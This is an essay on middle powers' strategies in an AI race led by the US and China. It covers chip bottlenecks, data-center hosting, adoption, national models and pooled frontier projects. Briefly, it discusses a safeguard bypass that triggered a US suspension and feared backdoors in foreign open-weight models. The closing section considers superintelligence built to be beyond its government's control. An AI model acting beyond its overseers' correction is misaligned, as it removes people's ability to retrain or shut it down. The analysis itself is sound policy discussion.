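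Taiwan licenses exports of sensitive technology, but American export rules also apply to TSMC because it uses American equipment and software. Taiwan also depends on American support against China. Both facts make it hard for Taiwan to threaten to withhold chips from the United States, though its chip industry gives the United States a strong reason to protect the island.

That reason would weaken if the factories moved. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and it already makes advanced chips there. The company may profit as much from American factories as from Taiwanese ones, but each one that opens reduces dependence on Taiwan a little. A government that relies on a company for influence also has to keep the company's most important work in the country.

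Advanced AI might speed this up by helping the United States automate its factories. Leicht replies that even a country that could make everything still gains by focusing on what it does best. He also argues that the United States needs its allies' industry to match China's, because AI multiplies the value of existing factories and armies. The reply is convincing for manufacturing in general, but less so for the few products that Washington considers vital, since a government will pay far above the market price to have those made at home.

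South Korea is a middle power with a bottleneck. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. The memory for a one-gigawatt site costs roughly $6.9 billion, about twice as much as the site's electricity over six years. The American company Micron also makes this memory, so South Korea's position is less secure than ASML's. But Micron could not quickly replace Samsung and SK Hynix, which can raise prices during the shortage without making threats.

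None of the three countries could easily withstand American retaliation, because all of them rely on the United States for part of their defense.

Supplying the industry has not guaranteed access to its models either. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos in April 2026 to a few organizations, all in the United States, according to Leicht. In June, a US export-control directive required the company to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. The suspension cut off Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean users too.

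The value of a niche therefore depends partly on what the great powers want from AI. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* considers several possibilities. If the United States and China mainly want to sell AI, a country needs only enough income to buy it, which a profitable niche can provide. If they treat AI as a weapon, they will share it only with partners that are hard to replace and can keep it from leaking. The events of April and June fit the second possibility better, but Fable went back on general sale, so American policy in 2026 mixes the two.

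### How long it takes to create a bottleneck

Most countries have no company like ASML, and they could not create one in time to matter in a race that may be decided within a few years. ASML was founded in 1984, and government subsidies paid for about half of its research in its early years. It began investing in EUV in the mid-1990s, but chipmakers did not use EUV machines for mass production until 2019. Developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars. ASML was also lucky that the American government had stopped funding its own EUV research and that Intel was looking for more suppliers.

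Chatham House admits that nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s as ASML is now. It recommends that governments look for existing strengths, concentrate on one or two, and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers. As a warning, it cites Britain's loss of control over DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million and which became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. But DeepMind might not have become one without Google's money and computers, so blocking the sale could have left Britain with a much smaller company.

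To address the time problem, Leicht proposes improving existing industries, such as German and Japanese manufacturing. This could bring returns within a few years, and the investment would still be useful if AI progress slowed. But few of these industries have a monopoly like ASML's, so they offer a country more income than influence. The proposal offers little to countries without a strong industrial base.

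### What a country gains by hosting data centers

A country without a scarce machine may still have electricity and land, which companies facing a seven-year wait in Virginia want. Chatham House suggests that Gulf states could use their abundant energy for computing, and Nordic countries their cool climate. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a site near Narvik in northern Norway with a planned capacity of 230 MW. The American and Emirati governments have agreed on a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. It includes a 1 GW project called Stargate UAE, whose first 200 MW was due in 2026. The largest AI site operating anywhere in late November 2026 was about 1.2 GW, so most of the Abu Dhabi campus is still only planned.

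A host country's income is modest relative to the investment. The owner of a one-gigawatt site would pay about $590 million a year for electricity at the American price Epoch AI assumes. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise another $71 million. Data centers employ few people once they are open. Meta expected about 500 permanent jobs when it announced Hyperion in 2024, which at $100,000 each would add $50 million. Together these come to about $710 million a year, or 8 percent of what it costs to own and run the site. Most of the rest goes to investors and to suppliers of chips and other equipment. The host also gets some temporary construction work and can tax the profit the owner reports there, though that profit may be small.

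Even the electricity revenue is a gain only if nobody else would have bought the power. The table compares the 7.1 TWh a one-gigawatt AI site uses in a year with approximate national electricity consumption.

| Country | Yearly electricity use | Share one site would add |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 20 TWh | 36% |
| Denmark | 37 TWh | 19% |
| Finland | 83 TWh | 9% |
| Norway | 140 TWh | 5% |
| United Arab Emirates | 160 TWh | 4% |

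Iceland has no power cable to another country, so it would have to build power plants for a large data center or take electricity from its aluminum smelters. Northern Norway is better placed because it produces more hydropower than it uses, and the lines to the south can carry only part of the surplus, which keeps local prices low. A data center can use that surplus, but as it shrinks, prices will rise for nearby households and factories. The IEA finds that planned data centers in Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids can now support, and it does not expect all of them to open.

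A quick connection is worth more to the companies than the cheap power that hosts tend to advertise. Power at half the American price would save the owner of a one-gigawatt site about as much in a year as opening two weeks earlier. A country will therefore find it hard to make up for a slow connection with a low price. One that can connect sites quickly has little reason to add tax breaks, and the one-cent tax would raise the owner's yearly cost by less than 1 percent.

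The strongest objection to hosting is that it gives a country no say over the models. The company decides what to run, and the chips remain subject to American export controls. The host could cut off the power, but it would lose the income from the site, and the company could send users' requests to another one.

The United Arab Emirates negotiated a better deal than most hosts could. It was the first foreign partner in the Stargate project, and Chatham House says it used its capital, energy and location to obtain investment and access to advanced models. It still depends on American technology. Norway also has capital and energy, but smaller Nordic countries would have less to offer.

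Chatham House advises countries that align with a great power to get written terms that guarantee access and state when either side may suspend the deal. A contract with a company would not bind the US government, as the suspension in June showed, but it would give the company an investment to protect and a reason to lobby for an exemption.

A host country could also ask for part of the computing capacity. If it reserved 5 percent of a one-gigawatt site for its universities, hospitals and companies, it would receive capacity that costs about $425 million a year to own and run, equal to nearly three quarters of the whole site's annual electricity bill. It could run open-weight models there even if an American developer withdrew its own models, but it would still need American permission to replace the chips.

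## Smaller countries as users and makers of specialized AI

A country that controls no bottleneck and has no spare electricity can still gain from AI by using it well. Hospitals, factories and ministries in most countries can rent the same models as their American counterparts, so their gains depend largely on how they change their work. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) call this the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. They argue that a middle power cannot decide how companies build AI, but it has working industries and public institutions to transform. It also saves the money it would have lost trying to catch up.

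Wide use of AI can matter more than having the best model. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best model raises a firm's output by 10 percent and a slightly older one raises it by 8 percent. A country where 60 percent of firms use the older model gains 4.8 percent, while a country where 30 percent use the best one gains 3 percent. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a press-release summary, claims that models close to the best are good enough for most work in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping.

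Second-best models are less adequate where people compete directly. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht compares such competition to high-frequency trading, where firms pay heavily to be microseconds faster, and warns that a government needs AI as good as its attackers' to defend itself. A hospital may therefore be able to use an older model for its records but need a newer one to defend its network. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that a lag of a few months hardly matters when a new material takes two years to reach production, but would matter more if AI sped up factories and testing.

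In the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball also leave open how governments will support their citizens if income shifts from wages to capital, and from their own countries to those where companies build AI. For example, a firm that replaces its accountants with a subscription to an American AI service may become more productive while its government loses tax revenue.

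### Singapore and Estonia

Singapore's government will not try to "outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI" because it cannot afford to, digital minister Josephine Teo (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. It wants companies to choose Singapore because people trust the AI systems tested and used there, and it plans to accredit private AI testers. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, Teo (2026) also promised to help 10,000 small and medium-sized firms use AI. The government is concentrating on connectivity, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance, which together make up over 40 percent of the economy.

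The share of Singaporean firms using AI has risen quickly, according to the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The table combines IMDA (2025) with newer figures from Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026).

| Firms using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized | 4.2% | 14.5% | 23.4% |
| Large | 44.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |

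Ready-made generative AI tools accounted for most of the increase in AI use among smaller firms in 2024. Buying such a tool is easy and may change little. *Adoption is not capability* (Sopri, 2026) argues that in many firms the entire AI capability depends on one person and could be lost if that person resigns.

The economic results so far look modest. Outside the information and communications sector, the value that digital technology added to Singapore's economy grew by 3.6 percent in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, while the share of smaller firms using AI rose by more than half. This modest growth does not prove that AI failed to help, because the figure covers every kind of digital technology and firms often take years to reorganize around a new tool. But the comparison suggests that governments should not treat the number of AI users as a measure of productivity.

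International comparisons support the claim that smaller countries can lead in AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4 percent in Singapore used generative AI in early 2026. The United States ranked 21st with 31.3 percent. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries. They count anyone who used generative AI during the period, so a student who asked one question counts as much as an engineer who worked with AI agents all day.

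Estonia has started with schools through its AI Leap program, which began in September 2025 and aimed to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students access to AI tools and train their teachers. A similar effort in the 1990s put computers and internet connections in Estonian schools. Estonia was not among the 25 countries with the highest use in Microsoft's ranking, but a school program would take years to affect the whole working-age population. To judge the program fairly, researchers would have to compare what students can do without the tools, because a chatbot can improve homework without teaching anything. Estonia also uses AI in its cyber defenses, according to RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025).

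Other countries can copy both programs, so neither gives its country a lasting monopoly. A monopoly matters less to a country adopting AI than to a supplier such as ASML, because a Singaporean clinic that works faster benefits even if an Estonian clinic does the same.

### Two national models

Switzerland and Singapore have also built models, for much less than Amazon spends on capital investment in a day. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, and published its training data and methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can check what went into it. About 40 percent of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

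AI Singapore, a government-funded program, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first versions from scratch, then switched to adapting foreign open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The table compares Apertus with an early and a later SEA-LION. It measures text in tokens, which are pieces of words. The number of calculations is estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

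| | Apertus 70B | SEA-LION 7B | Qwen-SEA-LION v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2025 | Late 2023 | November 2025 |
| Starting point | None | None | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |
| Weights | 70 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens | About 1 trillion tokens | Over 100 billion extra tokens |
| Calculations | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 extra |
| Energy used by the chips | About 5 GWh | About 0.05 GWh | Unknown |

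The Apertus team estimated the model's energy use by assuming that 4,096 chips would run for about 90 days. A one-gigawatt AI site running at full power would use the same amount of electricity in five hours. Renting the chips at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $22 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. The energy figure for SEA-LION 7B is a rough calculation from 256 chips running at 400 watts each for 22 days. In late 2023 Singapore budgeted S$70 million, a little over US$50 million, to develop the SEA-LION family further.

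Apertus did reasonably well on simple tests. Its team reported an average of 67.5 percent on six benchmarks of general language understanding, compared with 67.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model from the same year with less than half as many weights. Apertus did clearly worse in mathematics and coding. Qwen-SEA-LION ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages. But AI Singapore designed that test, and much of the model's ability comes from Alibaba's training.

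Actual use is hard to measure because anyone can download the weights and run them privately. The telecommunications company Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers, and the Indonesian technology group GoTo built its Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION. These examples show that the models have some commercial value, but not whether many people prefer them to ChatGPT or Gemini.

The gap in scale has kept growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way*. That is 40 times as many as Apertus has. But Apertus's smaller size makes it easier to run. At two bytes per weight, it needs about 140 gigabytes of memory and fits on one AI server, while Kimi K3 would need 5,600 gigabytes and several servers. A hospital could therefore run Apertus itself and keep patient data in the building.

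### Adapting a foreign model

Singapore saved a great deal of computing when it switched from training models to adapting existing ones. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and Singapore's extra 100 billion added about 0.3 percent. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training a finished model on a smaller collection of texts, such as court decisions or conversations in Thai. This shifts the model's weights toward the new material while preserving most of what it learned earlier. Another method uses even less computing because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Both methods can damage the model's other skills, so the developer has to test it again on tasks outside the new material.

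Cheap foreign models also lower the cost of adopting AI. Teo told a conference in July 2025 that innovations such as DeepSeek were "very welcome" because they bring costs down, as Fortune (2025) reports.

Fine-tuning leaves a country dependent on the original developer, though less so than a subscription, because nobody can switch off weights that a government has already downloaded. But Alibaba or Moonshot could stop publishing new weights, and the country's model would then slowly fall behind. Leicht thinks it unwise to assume that Chinese developers will keep giving away their best work. A fine-tuned model also inherits whatever the original developer put in, and GovInsider mentions fears of hidden backdoors for spyware. Publishing the training data, as the Apertus team did, makes such problems easier to investigate.

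Singapore has already changed its base model several times, which suggests that switching is fairly easy as long as several developers publish good model weights. Dependence on these developers becomes serious only if they all stop publishing them.

A more immediate danger is that general models become better at the tasks that specialized models are built for. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50 percent in Japanese and 70 percent in English on a broad knowledge test. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 percent in Japanese and 85 percent in English on a harder version. Microsoft links this improvement to faster AI adoption in Japan. OpenAI evidently did not need a Japanese national model to serve Japanese users well.

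The result may not hold for every language. The multilingual benchmark that Microsoft cites for its wider claim covers Indonesian but not Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese or Khmer, and some of the omitted languages have much less text to train on. A specialized model can also use data that the data's owner will not send abroad. But SEA-LION would have to be much better in those languages to make up for its weaker reasoning, and any lead it has is likely to shrink with each new general model. Fine-tuning is cheap, so Singapore can follow by adapting the next base model, whereas Switzerland would have to repeat a much larger training run. Apertus is easier to justify as a way to train researchers and keep one fully inspectable model available than as a competitor to the leading products.

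### Pooling money and computing

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates what a group of countries would need to reach the frontier together. It suggests starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, and inviting Britain, Japan and South Korea later. Their governments would pay most of the roughly $500 billion cost over four years and own the resulting company.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips in data centers with 5–6 GW of power | $275–300 billion |
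| Rented computing until these open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid work and power plants | $13 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Payments to voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht says his estimates could be far off. He budgets $3 billion for electricity, which would pay for only about a year of running 5 to 6 GW of computing at the price Epoch AI assumes. Correcting this would barely change the project's total cost of about $125 billion a year. That is less than Meta alone plans to spend in 2026 and around half a percent of the initial members' combined economic output.

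American opposition could stop the project more easily than a lack of money could. The coalition would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines if Washington blocks chip sales, and he hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the project. Washington could respond by offering chips and data centers to individual members if they leave the coalition. Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost, and he does not expect governments to take on the project.

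Leicht also rejects a cheaper project that would stay a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, a second-best model will not protect a country, and if it keeps selling them, importing is cheaper. This argument does not cover interruptions lasting weeks or months, when an older model could keep public services running. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht himself recommends a company such as France's Mistral as a shared European fallback.

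Europe already pools computing on a smaller scale. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, has a budget of about €202 million. The EU pays half, Finland a quarter, and a group of other European countries the rest. LUMI has about 12,000 AMD accelerators, which researchers in the participating countries can use. Chatham House puts the EU's investment in AI Factories, a network of shared computing centers, at €20 billion.

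Such centers help universities and startups but do not bring Europe near the frontier. In October 2025 the United States had about 14 times as much AI computing power as the other six G7 countries combined, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which argues that mid-sized economies should develop AI together.

Countries can also pool their purchases. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware, which would work only if governments agreed on what to buy. Each government would be tempted to let others pay, and Washington might offer separate deals to break up the group.

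Even a successful coalition would depend on others. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that no country can produce everything from raw materials and chips to models, and that a country that tries may provoke the coercion it fears. The paper, written for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, recommends small coalitions whose members make different parts of a product. Chips that use light, for example, are made with parts from French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies.

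Liu's example of Japan and South Korea supports only part of the argument. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers. South Korea reduced one dangerous dependence without becoming self-sufficient. A government can do the same for AI, for example by keeping a model and enough computers for essential services.

### When access is withheld

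In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Singapore is one of the world's heaviest users of AI, but according to ORF Middle East, one of its ministers, Tan Kiat How, told parliament on May 5 that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume early access to every frontier model.

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered even the company's foreign employees, and the government apparently issued it after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Its other models stayed available.

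Washington lifted the restrictions within three weeks, and Fable was back worldwide by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A firm that could switch to an older Claude model probably lost little in June. A longer or wider ban would do much more damage, particularly if attackers still had the best models.

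In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends different protections depending on how serious the threat is. Software that works with several models protects a buyer against price increases, and national agreements with developers can add guarantees. A country can prepare for a shortage, when exporters may serve their own customers first, by buying from providers in different places and keeping some computing at home. It cannot fully protect itself against being cut off, but it can run its most sensitive systems in secure domestic data centers and keep a weaker model in reserve. Apertus or a fine-tuned open-weight model could serve as that reserve.

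### If superintelligence makes every niche worthless

All of these strategies depend on other countries still having something worth trading or using. That might no longer be true if a superintelligence could design machines, run factories and invent substitutes. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a future in which the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output. It proposes that middle powers first keep enough economic and military strength to bargain, then use that strength to ensure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China crush them.

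Forethought recommends that these countries adopt American AI widely, so that developers would lose many customers if they cut access, and invest in the developers in return for guarantees. It suggests they could also host secure data centers and build the factories, robots and batteries that AI needs to affect the physical world. It does not recommend that they build their own frontier models.

This first stage might be enough if AI companies keep only a small share of the value their models create. Suppose AI companies in the United States keep 20 percent of the gains and the rest goes to the owners of the factories, brands and expertise that use AI. If three quarters of those owners are in other countries, those countries receive 60 percent of the gains. If AI companies keep 80 percent instead, the other countries receive only 15 percent. Competition among several developers would lower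 the AI companies' share, while superintelligence that could cheaply replace foreign factories and experts would raise it.

Forethought thinks the middle powers also need a credible alternative to American AI, and sees China as the only one. Under its proposal, they would support the United States as long as it shared its models, and threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if it stopped. Forethought admits that this is far outside current politics. The US government might doubt the threat, as it would a Dutch one, or respond by replacing the middle powers' factories sooner.

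The plan's most extreme suggestion is to give allies a way to destroy American data centers if the United States broke its promises after building superintelligence. A government would be unlikely to accept such a threat on its own territory, and a false alarm could start a war.

The second stage would limit what superintelligence does. It could still make Americans far richer than everyone else, but it would refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought suggests that developers could also train it to keep selling other countries equal access, which would protect their incomes as well as their independence.

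The United States would have some reasons to agree. It would give up the ability to conquer its allies, which Forethought assumes it does not want. In return, its allies would cooperate economically and would not attack its data centers or threaten nuclear war. The offer is most attractive while the race with China is close and the United States still needs foreign chips and machines. If American leaders expected to win without help, they would have less reason to accept limits. The United States would probably also want China's AI to obey the same rule.

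Making the promise last would be difficult. A later American government could retrain the AI, replace it or turn it off, so a binding promise would require AI that the government could no longer control. Many Americans would find that unacceptable, and people who worry about misaligned AI would have good reason to agree. Inspecting one training run would not be enough to reassure foreign governments, because they would have to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overcome the restriction.

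Forethought therefore expects any such transfer of control to be gradual. Middle powers could begin by asking the United States to publish the rules its government's AI systems follow, and to design military AI that obeys international law. The United States could agree to both measures without giving up control, and they would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. A determined president could still break these commitments, but they would give officials, companies and allies a chance to object before the systems became too powerful to resist.
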